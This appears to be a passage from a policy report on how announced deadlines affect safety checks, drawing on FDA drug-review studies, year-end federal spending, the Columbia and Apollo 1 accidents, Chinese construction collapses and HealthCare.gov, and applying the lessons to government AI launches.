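FDA staff members Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple questioned how robust the 2008 paper's findings were in the same journal that year. Nardinelli and Lanthier returned to the subject in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors* (2017), written with Andreas Schick, Kathleen Miller and Gerald Dal Pan. They used a new dataset, an internal FDA database of 219 drugs submitted after November 1997 and on sale before the end of 2009, and followed the drugs until July 2016. They found no link between when in the review a drug was approved and later black-box warnings or safety withdrawals.

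Only 11 of the 219 drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, and 30 received a new black-box warning. With so few events, a study can miss a large effect, so this result is weak evidence that no effect exists. Having so few events also makes Carpenter's estimate for withdrawals unreliable. Before the dispute began, *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Hass, Lutter and colleagues, 2006), which Nardinelli co-wrote, called withdrawals a problematic measure because they are rare and depend on more than a drug's safety.

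Schick and colleagues also conclude that reviewers could not have foreseen these later problems from the data in front of them. If they are right, another month of reading would not have helped, and haste can't explain why drugs approved near the deadline do worse. But they tested only features of an application that are easy to quantify, such as the number of patients in the trials. Reviewers read much more than that, in applications that can run to 100,000 pages.

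In one of their positive findings, priority drugs, which have the shorter review deadline, were 3.51 times as likely to receive a later black-box warning. The shorter deadline may not be the reason. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA officials pointed out that priority drugs treat more serious conditions, for which doctors accept more inherent risk.

A third team, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), agreed with Carpenter on the deadline. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* covers 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. The team counted several kinds of safety problem, which gave them far more events to analyze, and 32% of the drugs had at least one. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.90 times the rate of safety problems, with a 95% range of 1.19 to 3.05. This is probably the best single estimate available, and it is much smaller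 than Carpenter's figure for withdrawals.

Downing and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety problems of other drugs, so speed alone does not seem to cause the problems. Reviewers may finish the safest drugs quickly, but that would support the rival explanation, that the drugs left near the deadline are the difficult cases. Together, the studies make it more likely than not that the deadline has a real effect, though harder drugs account for an unknown part of the measured difference.

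The research also comes from a small group of researchers. Forrest and colleagues searched for studies of what influences FDA approvals besides clinical evidence and found 15, five of them led by Carpenter. Ten of the 15 mainly measured how fast the FDA acted rather than how well it decided.

### December and other unofficial dates

Money is tied to the drug review deadline, while many AI target dates carry no penalty. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) offers evidence on whether dates without penalties matter, because it studies dates that no law or agency had set. It covers 3,312 US drug applications approved between 1980 and 2016, and 4,871 approvals from the European Union, several of its members, the United Kingdom, Japan, China and South Korea.

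December accounted for 15.07% of US drug approvals, about twice the average for the other months, and 21.06% of approvals in the international sample, almost three times the average. Approvals also bunched in the last third of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, and in China, Japan and South Korea in the week before Lunar New Year, but neither holiday had that effect in countries that don't widely celebrate it.

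Formal deadlines can't easily explain this pattern, because review periods differ from country to country and each drug's review starts on a different day. Cohen and colleagues found no regulator with a quota for the calendar year. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so an informal quota should have produced a surge that month. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers want to finish pending work before a holiday or a new year.

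They then counted reports of suspected side effects, comparing drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports in both the United States and Europe. The US estimate is barely statistically significant, and a different statistical model gives roughly double the number of US reports for December drugs but leaves the European result uncertain. December drugs had less time on the market than drugs approved earlier in the same year, which should have reduced their number of reports.

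A count of reports is a poor measure of danger, because a safe drug that millions take can produce more reports than a dangerous one that few take. For the US drugs, Cohen and colleagues therefore added controls for the number of prescriptions. Converted from their logarithmic estimates into approximate percentages, the results are:

| When the FDA approved the drug | Extra reports of any kind | Extra reports of deaths |
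|---|---|---|
| December | 41% | 24% |
| Last third of a month | 19% | 9% |
| Week before Thanksgiving | 223% | 226% |
| Week before Lunar New Year | 34% (could be chance) | 67% |

The December and month-end figures are plausible, but the Thanksgiving figures are hard to believe, since a few hurried days seem unlikely to triple the number of deaths linked to a drug. Regulators approve few drugs in any one week of the year, so a handful linked to many deaths could produce that result.

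Lunar New Year was meant as a check, because American reviewers have no reason to rush approvals before it. US drugs approved in the week before the holiday should therefore have about as many reports as other drugs. The difference in total reports could be chance, but these drugs have 67% more reports of deaths, which is statistically significant. Something other than haste can thus produce differences this large in the data, which weakens the evidence from holidays in general.

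The evidence from workload is better. When the FDA has approved few drugs by the end of November, its reviewers have more to catch up on. Cohen and colleagues could not see how many applications were waiting, so they used December's share of the year's approvals as a stand-in. When that share rose by nine percentage points, the average December drug had about 10% more reports in the United States, with a similar increase in Europe. A fixed difference between December drugs and others would not by itself explain why the gap in reports grows in busier Decembers.

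### Harder drugs and well-timed applications

Cohen and colleagues tested whether regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year. They assumed that unfamiliar drugs are harder to judge, so they checked whether each drug's molecule differed from earlier ones and whether it was the first drug to act on a particular target in the body. December drugs were no more novel than others by either measure. US drugs approved at the end of a month were slightly more likely to have a new kind of molecule, but the difference could be chance. Reviewers did not spend longer on December drugs either. Neither novelty measure accounts for ambiguous trial results, which can make even a chemically familiar drug hard to judge.

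Companies might also time their applications so that a tired reviewer approves a weak drug in December. They would have to submit standard drugs in February, under the ten-month clock, and priority drugs in June, under the six-month clock. Cohen and colleagues collected application dates for US drugs approved after 1998 and worked out when each review was due. They found no surge of applications with December due dates, and drugs due in December had no more reports of side effects than others. The extra reports were for drugs that the FDA approved in December, whenever they were due.

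Cohen and colleagues argue that hurried reviewers approve drugs instead of rejecting them because approvals are visible and harms come later. FDA commissioners announce the year's total of new drugs, and the agency cites its output when it asks Congress for money. Companies and patients protest at a rejection, but nobody can identify the people a rejected drug would have hurt. This is Holmström and Milgrom's problem of the visible task and the hidden one, and it arises here without a bonus or a formal target. Approval may also be the default, since the FDA approves about 60% of applications.

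### Deaths and benefits

Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. The United States and the European Union together approve about 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved at another time has about 1,200 reports of side effects. If each December drug has 20% more reports than that, the total is roughly 18,500 additional reports. In the US data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, and applying that rate to the additional reports gives the lower estimate of about 1,400 deaths.

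Their total is lower because they assume that regulators would have approved all of these drugs anyway, only with better labels and doses, and because they leave out harms short of death. But they also count each reported death as caused by the drug, when a report records only a suspicion. And they attribute the full 20% to haste, though some of it may come from differences between drugs that the controls missed. The estimate is better read as an indication of how much harm there could be than as a count of victims.

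Carpenter and colleagues are more careful with similar data. They link each safety withdrawal to 29,741 additional reports of deaths, but decline to attribute any of those deaths to the deadline, because many side effects go unreported and a report is not proof of what killed a patient.

Cohen and colleagues say the effect on public welfare would be unclear even if all the deaths were real. A regulator that is too cautious keeps useful drugs from patients, some of whom die waiting, so haste might move it closer to the right standard. Side-effect databases don't record the people a drug saved. At $885,000 a life, a low value taken from past government payouts, 1,400 deaths come to about $1.2 billion a year. They say faster approval would have to be worth at least that much to justify the harm. They add that a regulator that is too strict should relax its standards all year, since drugs that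 reach a reviewer in December shouldn't get an easier examination than those that arrive in May.

### Smoothing and a holding tank

Cohen and colleagues suggest two remedies and call both imperfect. The first is to smooth approvals over the year, for example by forbidding a regulator to approve more than twice as many drugs in one month as it averaged over the previous 11. That cap would do little in the United States, where an average December has just under twice as many approvals as other months, but it would affect the other regulators far more. A cap would also delay some good drugs, and reviewers might respond by rushing in November.

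The second remedy is to let regulators approve drugs in late December but keep those drugs off the market until another evaluation in early January, when the pressure has passed. This adds work only for the drugs where the evidence suggests a problem. However, it also gives the original reviewer an excuse to be careless, since somebody else will look again. A ministry could do the same with an AI system by finishing it on the announced date and keeping it from the public until a second team had repeated the most important tests. The minister would then have to announce on that date that the system was finished, not that it was in use.

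### Money that expires in September

Most US agencies lose any money they have not committed by the end of the fiscal year on 30 September. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2013) examined 14.6 million federal contracts from 2004 to 2009. Agencies committed 8.7% of their contract spending in the last week of the fiscal year, 4.9 times the average for other weeks.

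Liebman and Mahoney judged quality by the government's own ratings of 686 large information technology projects with planned spending of $130 billion. Projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower rating, depending on which other project features they took into account. These projects scored an average of one point lower on a scale from 0 to 10.

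A few very large projects account for much of the difference. Of the money committed in the last week of the year, 48.7% went to projects in the lower two of five rating bands, compared with 8.6% in the rest of the year. If each project counts equally, the shares are 10.6% and 5.7%. About 96 projects began in the last week, so about ten did poorly, compared with the five or six that would have been normal. With controls, the unweighted gap is still statistically significant, but it is much smaller than the gap measured by spending.

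The low ratings are the judgement of each agency's chief information officer. Projects from the last week were not significantly worse on the separate scores for cost and schedule, though agencies can reset the milestones behind those scores. An officer who remembered the September rush might mark a project down for it, so Liebman and Mahoney checked whether officers who had been in the job longer were harsher, and found that they were not. The gap was also about the same size among projects from the same contracting office, so it does not seem to come from careless offices that always leave things late.

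Haste is only one possible reason for the lower ratings. An agency may also save its least useful projects for September and buy them if money is left over, and those projects would be poor even without a rush. Liebman and Mahoney can't say how much each explanation contributes. They do find one sign that competition was a weaker check in the last week. The share of spending on competitive contracts that attracted only one bid rose by 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 20%, perhaps because rivals had less time to respond.

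The Department of Justice may carry unspent money over into a fund for technology projects, so its technology budget does not face the same deadline. The department committed only 3.4% of its technology spending in the last week of the fiscal year, compared with 12.1% at other agencies, while its spending on everything else still surged. This is good evidence that the expiry date causes the rush. It cannot show whether removing the date improves quality, because only one of the department's rated projects began in the last week.

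A complete exemption may not be necessary. In a simulation by Liebman and Mahoney, one extra month to spend leftover money brought 41% of the benefit of unlimited carry-over, and four extra months brought 90%. The simulated agencies do not procrastinate, but real ones might, and Liebman and Mahoney accept that a year-end deadline can get agencies to go ahead with useful projects that would otherwise languish.

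### From drugs to AI

The December results matter most for AI because they suggest that a date can affect decisions without a penalty, a law or even an announcement. China's AI Plus percentages carry no stated penalty either, and the drug evidence is a reason not to dismiss them on that ground alone. But drug reviewers knew exactly when December ended and which files they still had to finish, while an official working toward a national penetration rate has no comparable set of files.

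The drug evidence also suggests that an independent tester with the power to stop a launch may not be enough to protect safety work. The FDA can block any new drug, yet approvals still bunched before its deadlines. Its reviewers were independent of the manufacturers, but the agency's income depended on meeting those deadlines. A tester therefore also needs a budget and a reputation that a late launch would not harm.

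The drug studies may understate the danger for AI in one respect. A drug company's delays don't use up the reviewer's time, but most AI launch dates, like the FDA's own for its Elsa assistant, apply to the builder, so overruns can reduce the time left for testing. A fixed period for outside testing is closer to a drug review deadline. For some models, a US framework offers the government up to 30 days for such testing before release. Even the FDA's priority reviewers had about six times as long.

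Researchers are unlikely to repeat these studies for AI soon, because there are too few comparable decisions. Suppose 5% of AI systems launched without a deadline develop a serious fault, and a deadline raises that to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 430 systems in each group. The systems would also have to be similar enough to compare, unlike, for example, a school tutoring program and a military drone.

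Harm from AI is also harder to count than harm from drugs. A drug keeps the same formula for years, and doctors know how to report a suspected reaction to it. An AI supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year, so a fault that appears in the autumn may be unrelated to the tests a ministry skipped in the spring. People harmed by the system may not know it played a part. A pupil who learns a wrong method from a tutoring program, or a patient whose file a program ranks too low, has no obvious reason to complain. A small number of complaints after a hurried launch is therefore poor evidence that the system was safe.

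## Accident investigations of state projects with announced dates

The drug studies link deadlines to later harm, but the researchers could not see which checks a reviewer had shortened. Accident investigators often can, because they read internal emails and question the people who made the decisions. However, they study one project at a time, and usually one that failed.

The fullest investigation of a deadline concerns the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the physical cause to a piece of insulating foam that came off the shuttle's fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch and made a hole in the heat shield of the left wing. When the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days later, hot air came through the hole and melted the wing's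 aluminium structure. The board examined more than 30,000 documents, held more than 200 formal interviews, and gave NASA's history and organisation as much weight as the foam.

### How NASA used up its slack

In 2001 the International Space Station was over budget and behind schedule, and NASA had to show the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. It promised to launch Node 2, a section that would complete the station's American core, on 19 February 2004. If it failed, it risked losing political support for enlarging the station. Sean O'Keefe, who became NASA's administrator, had proposed the management plan while at the White House budget office.

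The date came out of a planning exercise after a review recommended saving money by limiting shuttle flights to the station to four a year. Nobody meant it to be harsh, and by all accounts it was realistic at first. Managers assumed they could postpone it if they had to.

The schedule lost its slack in the summer of 2002, when technical problems grounded the whole shuttle fleet. NASA had previously been able to fly its missions in almost any order, but station parts had to go up in a fixed order, so each late flight now delayed the ones behind it. By late summer NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in under 16 months. In September managers moved four of the launches, but according to the email announcing the changes, the Node 2 launch "remains 2/19/04". NASA was now in the same position as the imaginary ministry with the 24-month project.

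Each month, programme managers told O'Keefe how many days of margin they had left before the Node 2 launch, and the subject usually filled more than half of their slides. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. Staff won praise for every extra day they found. Holmström and Milgrom distinguish tasks that are easy to observe, as saving days was here, from tasks that are hard to observe, such as testing.

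To regain time, NASA managers reduced the requirements for structural inspections of the shuttle and cut the set of tests on station hardware at Kennedy Space Center, among other steps listed in slides shown to O'Keefe in December 2002. The board found that NASA skipped or deferred some tests that it had previously called requirements. Seven flight controllers lacked current certification during Columbia's last mission, and the board thought managers had either accepted the delay in recertifying them or been too busy to notice it. NASA's own rules required these checks, so skipping or deferring them counts as cutting corners, but these lapses don't explain the foam strike.

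The time saved was not enough to meet the target date. By December, managers thought Node 2 would most likely fly between 19 March and 19 April 2004, but NASA kept the official target and was taking on extra risk to meet it.

### The foam loss of October 2002

On 7 October 2002 the shuttle Atlantis lost a block of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches from the left bipod ramp, which is insulation near where the shuttle joins its fuel tank. The foam hit one of the booster rockets and left damage three inches deep. NASA's design requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris like this.

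When something went seriously wrong on a flight, NASA could declare an in-flight anomaly. It then had to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove that it didn't threaten the vehicle or crew. The group that examined launch photographs recommended declaring one for the foam loss, but a committee chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, decided not to. NASA had noticed foam loss from this ramp on three earlier flights and had declared an anomaly each time.

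The committee instead told the fuel tank engineers to find the cause and propose a remedy by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to launch on 10 November. Managers later moved the deadline again, to after Columbia's flight, which allowed two launches before the engineers had to report.

At a review on 31 October, the manager responsible for the tank presented the case for flying. Two of his points were wrong because the ramp's design had changed since the flights he used for comparison. Others were true but irrelevant, such as the long experience of the people who applied the foam. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area. The board later found that foam had come off the ramp on seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. The managers at the review accepted the risk and approved the launch.

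The rules required managers to discuss open anomalies before a launch, but not open tasks. Because the October foam loss was an open task and had not been declared an anomaly, they did not have to discuss it before Columbia's launch in January, and the papers for the final review contain no discussion of it. After foam hit Columbia, NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers declined to obtain any.

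Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had attended the October review and was also helping to prepare the next launch. While Columbia was in orbit, she looked up the reasons her colleagues had given for flying after the Atlantis foam loss. "Rationale was lousy then and still is," she wrote to Dittemore. The board found that most of her questions about the foam concerned the next flight, and that managers worried mostly about how the strike would affect the schedule.

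It is hard to know whether declaring an anomaly would have saved the crew. The board thought managers might have responded differently to the strike or not launched Columbia at all. But NASA had closed earlier anomalies without stopping the foam loss. In 1992 one office closed an anomaly two days before the next flight by calling the damage an accepted risk, and its successors could have done the same in 2002.

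### Managers and workers disagree

The board asked staff whether they had been under undue pressure to meet the Node 2 date. Various senior managers said they definitely had not, but workers in both the shuttle and station programmes described considerable pressure and a growing worry about safety. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, as saying that every manager denied the pressure and every worker reported it. The board concluded that the weight of the evidence supported the workers.

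Both groups had motives to distort the truth after an accident. The workers are more believable, because several brought up the date before anyone asked about it and the 2002 slides and emails support their account. But the managers may have been sincere. A manager willing to postpone a launch if someone shows that it is unsafe may feel that there is no pressure. At NASA, according to the board, nobody wanted to be the one to say that the date was impossible. Austin's developers hide their delays for the same reason.

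One worker told the board that the schedule probably affected decisions subconsciously, even though nobody wanted it to. If that is right, asking officials whether a deadline influenced them is a poor way to find out, because a minister who honestly denies that a launch date affected testing may not know whether it did.

The board wrote that aggressive schedules are often a sign of a healthy institution. It recommended a flight schedule that matched NASA's available resources, with regular checks on the risk that each deadline added. Cowing similarly argues for milestones because, without an agreed date, teams whose work has to fit together would all follow different timetables.

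After the accident, NASA changed how it announced dates. O'Keefe gave 11 March 2004 as a "no earlier than" date for the next flight and said that everyone at the agency needed to know the schedule was flexible. Some members of Congress thought even that date was too optimistic, and the shuttle did not fly again until July 2005. A "no earlier than" date gives planners something to work towards without committing the agency to meet it. A ministry could announce the arrival of an AI system in the same way, provided it did not treat the earliest date as the expected one.

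### How much the date explains

In the Columbia case, NASA downgraded the foam problem in October 2002, after adopting the Node 2 date in 2001. But it had begun tolerating falling foam long before then. Debris did so much damage on Columbia's first flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles. By 1990 staff had begun to describe foam strikes as a maintenance matter. In 1992 NASA launched a shuttle for the first time with a foam anomaly from the previous flight still unresolved.

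The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people come to accept events that are not supposed to happen, because the last few times did no serious harm. By 2002, a NASA manager could believe that foam from the shuttle's fuel tank was harmless even without the pressure of a deadline.

Money was another cause. NASA had been through years of budget cuts and downsizing, and the board thought that cuts to camera teams had weakened the agency's ability to film launches. NASA had also been warned in 1990, when Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who later co-wrote the model of engineering shortcuts, and Paul Fishback estimated that failed heat-shield tiles would destroy a shuttle on about one flight in 1,000, with debris accounting for 40% of that risk. NASA praised their work but, in the board's view, never made full use of it, which a date adopted in 2001 can't explain.

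Managers also faced a more immediate deadline when they made the October decision. The crew aboard the station was approaching a 180-day limit on time in orbit, and a shuttle had to collect them by early December. Managers would have had this reason to keep flying even if nobody had promised Node 2 for February 2004.

The evidence of a link to the announced date varies by check. Managers' slides listed reduced inspections and tests as ways to regain time, which is about as clear as such evidence gets. No comparable document connects the date to decisions about the foam. In its formal finding, the board says only that the schedule "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including those about the October foam loss. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it says that the pressure "unquestionably affected Columbia", but the more cautious wording is better supported.

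The closest thing to a comparison is NASA's earlier conduct. Before the Node 2 date was set, staff noticed foam loss from the ramp three times, and NASA declared an anomaly each time. It did not declare one for the Atlantis flight, the first time staff noticed such a loss after the date was set. This suggests that the date had an effect, but the Atlantis flight came ten years after the last of the three earlier cases, and much else had changed. The date probably contributed to the foam decision, but NASA could well have made the same decision without it.

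The loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 had a similar history. Seals in the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights, and NASA took the success of those flights as evidence that the seals were safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, wrote that launch schedules make this problem worse because engineers often can't work fast enough to satisfy strict certification rules and still launch on time. In those cases, he wrote, "subtly, and often with apparently logical arguments, the criteria are altered" so that flights can be certified on schedule.

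An auditor could easily miss that safety rules were relaxed to meet a launch date, because every flight meets the rules in force on the day. Similarly, a ministry that lowers the pass mark for an AI system three weeks before launch will still have a complete set of passed tests. To find this kind of corner-cutting, the auditor has to compare the rules over time.

### Bridges finished for anniversaries

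Some Chinese local officials have hurried to complete public works in time for a political anniversary. The best-known failure is a bridge in Fenghuang county, Hunan, which collapsed during construction in 2007, killing 64 people and injuring 22. The journalist He Na (2011) reports in *'Tribute projects' built on shaky ground* that the local quality inspection department blamed the construction company, which it said had greatly shortened the building period to finish the bridge in time for the 50th anniversary of the surrounding prefecture.

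The case is weaker evidence than Columbia, even though an anniversary can't be postponed. The inspectors' finding concerns the length of the building period, not any particular check. The inspectors were also responsible for the quality of local construction, which gave them a reason to blame the builder. They did so without saying who had tied the bridge to the anniversary.

He Na gives other examples. About 30 of the 80 railings on a Zhengzhou bridge built for the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic were broken in under two years. A bridge over the Yangtze in Wuhan had needed major repairs almost every year since 2000. A subway tunnel in Hangzhou collapsed during construction in 2008, killing 21 workers. All these projects had special completion deadlines, but He Na chose them for an article about such deadlines, so they can't show how often hurried projects fail.

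Liu Qinglong, a sociologist at Tsinghua University, told He Na that local leaders generally serve for five years and are promoted for finishing large projects in that time. Any later repairs or deaths are the next leader's responsibility. The developers in Austin's factory example took their shortcut for much the same reason. An official who brings an AI system into schools can also expect to change jobs before anyone measures what the pupils learned.

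The experts He Na interviewed disagreed about the remedy. Zhou Hongjun, a law professor, wanted leaders to remain personally liable for life. Zhao Jian, an economist at Beijing Jiaotong University, thought the fines were too small to deter anyone, which is the problem with capped penalties in Garber and Paté-Cornell's model. Liu doubted that harsher punishment would change much as long as superiors judged officials by economic growth and the number of big projects. He wanted officials' assessments to include opinion polls as well, so that the people who used a bridge would have some say in the careers of the officials who built it.

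### The Fengcheng cooling tower

On 24 November 2016, part of a half-built cooling tower at the Fengcheng coal power plant in Jiangxi province collapsed in 24 seconds, bringing down the construction platform inside it. The official inquiry put the death toll at 73, one fewer than in early reports.

In *Safety Risk Estimation of Construction Project Based on Energy Transfer Model*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2022) reconstructed the accident from the official investigation report, interviews and two expert seminars. The construction company had proposed to reach the top of the tower by the end of the year, and the parties cut the construction period from 212 days to 110. The builder, the general contractor and the supervising firm did not assess whether the shorter schedule was safe or draw up new safety measures for it.

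On 13 September, the plant's owner, Jiangxi Ganneng, had launched a 100-day drive to speed up the work (China Daily, 2016). According to BIV's *All but three of 70 workers on site killed in construction disaster*, the company told workers to hurry while heeding safety rules, but the instruction gave them no extra time to do so. On the morning of the collapse, the tower stood at 76.7 of its planned 165 metres. With 37 days left in the year, the crew would have had to add about 2.4 metres a day to finish on time.

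New concrete can't carry much load until it hardens, and cold weather slows the hardening. The temperature had dropped suddenly, and the crew removed the moulds supporting the concrete too soon. A section of wall collapsed, and the falling material hit the platform where most of the men were working. Extra inspectors or workers don't make concrete harden faster, so when the building period was nearly halved, the plan for removing the moulds needed a new assessment.

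Accounts of the official findings vary in how much they discuss the schedule. China Daily's *Investigation finds fault in fatal collapse* (2017) summarises the State Council team's conclusions without mentioning the schedule. The team found that the builder had removed the supports improperly and that the contractor had failed to review the construction plan or stop the illegal removal. The authorities disciplined 47 officials and took criminal measures against 31 people.

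A court was more explicit about the schedule. *第十一期 第1/6个案例* (2020), from the labour-rights group China Labour Bulletin, summarises the court's findings that the owner, contractor, supervising firm and builder had launched the 100-day drive together, and that this had clearly shortened the construction period. The court also found that the construction plan had serious defects and that the labour crew had decided for itself when to remove the moulds. Most troubling, the supervising firm was there to stop unsafe work but had joined a campaign to finish sooner. A tester who helps to plan an AI launch risks losing independence in the same way.

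Fengcheng passes the timing test because the drive began ten weeks before the collapse. It also passes the link test for the shortened schedule, which the court traced to the drive. The connection between that schedule and the early removal of the moulds is an inference, though a reasonable one.

It is much less clear that a government target date was responsible. The companies set the 110-day schedule. Zhang and colleagues say that local governments were pressing for political achievements, but also mention soaring coal prices. BIV reports that the province wanted to raise its generating capacity from 16 to 30 gigawatts, while Beijing was asking local governments to slow coal plant construction. If officials contributed to the rush, they were local officials working against national policy.

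Competition and corruption are plausible alternative explanations. In Zhou, *74 lives in one accident*, the construction safety researcher Fang Dongping says that companies are more likely to win a contract if they promise to finish faster. Xinhua's *China puts 25 under investigation for deadly accident* (2017) reports suspected bribery, dereliction of duty and bidding irregularities. A builder chosen through a corrupt tender might have removed the moulds too early even with the original 212 days.

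A cooling tower at Willow Island, West Virginia, failed during construction in a similar way. Lew and Fattal report in *Analysis of Construction Conditions Affecting the Structural Response of the Cooling Tower* that the initial American investigation concluded the builders had most probably loaded the concrete before it was strong enough. The same physical mistake can therefore happen without Chinese officials seeking promotion. But the case is a proper comparison only if the Willow Island builders were in no hurry, which an analysis of loads and concrete can't establish.

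### A website with a signed acceptance of risk

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying health insurance, resembles an AI system more than a bridge does. The 2010 health-care law required insurance exchanges to be running by January 2014, and the health department chose to open enrolment on 1 October 2013. The site opened that day and almost immediately stopped working for most visitors.

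Four days before the launch, Marilyn Tavenner, head of the agency responsible for the site, signed its authority to operate, the US government's formal decision that a system's security risk is acceptable and that the system may be switched on. Her staff had told her in writing that they had completed only part of the security assessment, because the system was not ready, and that the untested parts created a high risk. They recommended accepting the risk so that the site could open on time. The authority lasted six months, and the plan called for a full security test within 60 to 90 days of the launch.

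This decision both waived the check and postponed it until after launch. The evidence linking it to the launch date is stronger than the evidence for Columbia's foam, because the officials recorded their reason before they knew how the launch would go. They also handled the omission fairly responsibly, since Tavenner accepted the risk under her own name and her staff set a date for the missing test.

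In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirmed that HealthCare.gov had gone live with incomplete security tests and security plans. But the site became notorious because too many people tried to use it and its software had too many faults, not because of a security failure. A 2016 case study by the health department's inspector general blamed the absence of clear leadership above all. It also found that officials had spent so long settling policy that they left too little time to build the site, and that they had failed to act on repeated warnings.

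Several states built their own exchanges for the same opening day. Kentucky's worked fairly well, while Oregon's could not enrol people online. Their shared deadline cannot explain why some did so much better than others. But the comparison doesn't rule out harm from the deadline, because every exchange might have opened in better condition with another six months.

### Why disasters make a poor sample

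These cases are well known because something went wrong, so it is easy to misjudge from them how often announced dates do harm. Suppose that nine in ten large state projects have an announced date. About nine in ten of the projects that end in disaster will then have one too, even if dates make no difference. Fang says that builders in China are almost always rushing. If so, an investigator will find that nearly any Chinese construction project was rushed, whether or not it had an accident. Apollo, which had a presidential deadline for reaching the Moon, would appear on a list of disasters for its fatal fire in 1967, but the list would omit its successful landings.

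A list of accidents also leaves out projects that cut corners and were lucky. The shuttle that flew between Atlantis's October mission and Columbia's last one had the same type of foam ramp, still unrepaired, and the same poor justification for flying. It returned safely, but it had launched at night, so NASA had no pictures and never learned whether foam came off.

According to the board's figures, seven of the 72 flights with usable pictures lost foam from the ramp, and one of the seven was destroyed. At a rate of one loss in 72 flights, NASA would have had about an 87% chance of flying all ten missions needed to reach Node 2 without the accident, even if it had not fixed the ramp. This estimate is rough because it relies on a single accident, but luck could have hidden the danger even if the true chance were somewhat different. If the flights had succeeded, the Node 2 campaign might now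 be an example of how a firm deadline rescued a failing programme.

Hindsight is another difficulty. The slides at the October 2002 review listed three earlier foam losses from the ramp in more than 100 flights. The board later knew of five, because it ordered a search of old pictures that found two nobody had noticed. The danger therefore looked smaller to the managers than it does now. They deserve only some sympathy, because the pictures were in NASA's own files.

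Investigators' findings also depend on how widely they look. The Columbia board set out to study NASA's history and politics because it thought investigators too often blamed only the last step before an accident. Investigators who look that widely at a large state project will nearly always find some schedule pressure, while those who stop at the physical cause, as the American study of Willow Island largely did, may miss pressure that mattered.

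Records made before a failure are the best protection against hindsight bias. In December 2002, before Columbia was lost, the managers who briefed O'Keefe listed the inspections and tests they had reduced, as evidence that they were protecting the date well. They had no reason then to invent a connection between the cuts and the schedule.

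## State programmes that kept or raised safety under a public date

President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon "before this decade is out". NASA was working to that date when a fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, and it kept the date afterwards. Readers can therefore compare how one organisation treated safety before and after the fire under the same deadline, a comparison that accident reports usually lack.

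### Apollo before the fire

NASA's first estimates put a Moon landing in 1967. According to American Spacecraft's *The NASA Position*, the agency's administrator, James Webb, knew that space projects often ran late and suggested promising a landing by the end of the decade instead, which gave NASA two more years to solve problems. A history on NASA's website describes an early internal schedule that still allowed for a landing attempt in the second half of 1967, so the public date left room for delays.

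Apollo also had money. In a memo reproduced in his NASA-published memoir, Robert Seamans, the agency's general manager in 1961, told Webb that more funding could bring the first landing forward from 1973 to 1970. When a congressman asked him about a 1967 landing, he did not rule it out but said it would take greatly increased funding. By NASA's count, the programme at one time employed 400,000 Americans.

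On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee were in a sealed spacecraft, rehearsing a launch planned for the following month. The cabin was filled with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure. A fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc, and the rising pressure held the inward-opening hatch shut until the men had lost consciousness.

The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* describe a hurried organisation. NASA issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure at 5:30 the evening before the test. Its rules required managers to complete and sign a list of conditions for starting, but they skipped this check and agreed orally to go ahead. The contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders outstanding, and nobody had vibration-tested a complete spacecraft. But the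 board found that the late revisions did not contribute to the fire, and its findings do not name the landing date as a cause.

In *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), the US Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences blamed overconfidence, finding no other explanation for so many trained people missing the danger. It noted that NASA had used pure oxygen for years without a fire in its spacecraft, and that nobody had classed the test as hazardous. However, Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, mentions a General Electric manager who warned NASA in September 1966 about fires on the ground.

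The best evidence that the schedule kept safety improvements out of the spacecraft is Webb's own testimony. He told the committee in November 1967 that the redesigned spacecraft used some knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule", and he gave the removal of combustible material as an example. Webb had strong reason to deny this, so his admission deserves more weight than the managers' denials after Columbia. It suggests that the effects of the schedule and overconfidence combined, since people who did not expect a fire would have thought it excessive to delay the programme to remove flammable material.

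### How NASA met the date anyway

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA classed every test in pure oxygen as hazardous, trained rescue crews and set up a flight safety office independent of the flight programme. It replaced the hatch, which had taken at least 90 seconds to open, and strictly limited flammable material in the cabin. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences considered that limit the most important improvement. Engineers also set fire to full-scale mock-ups to see how far the flames would spread.

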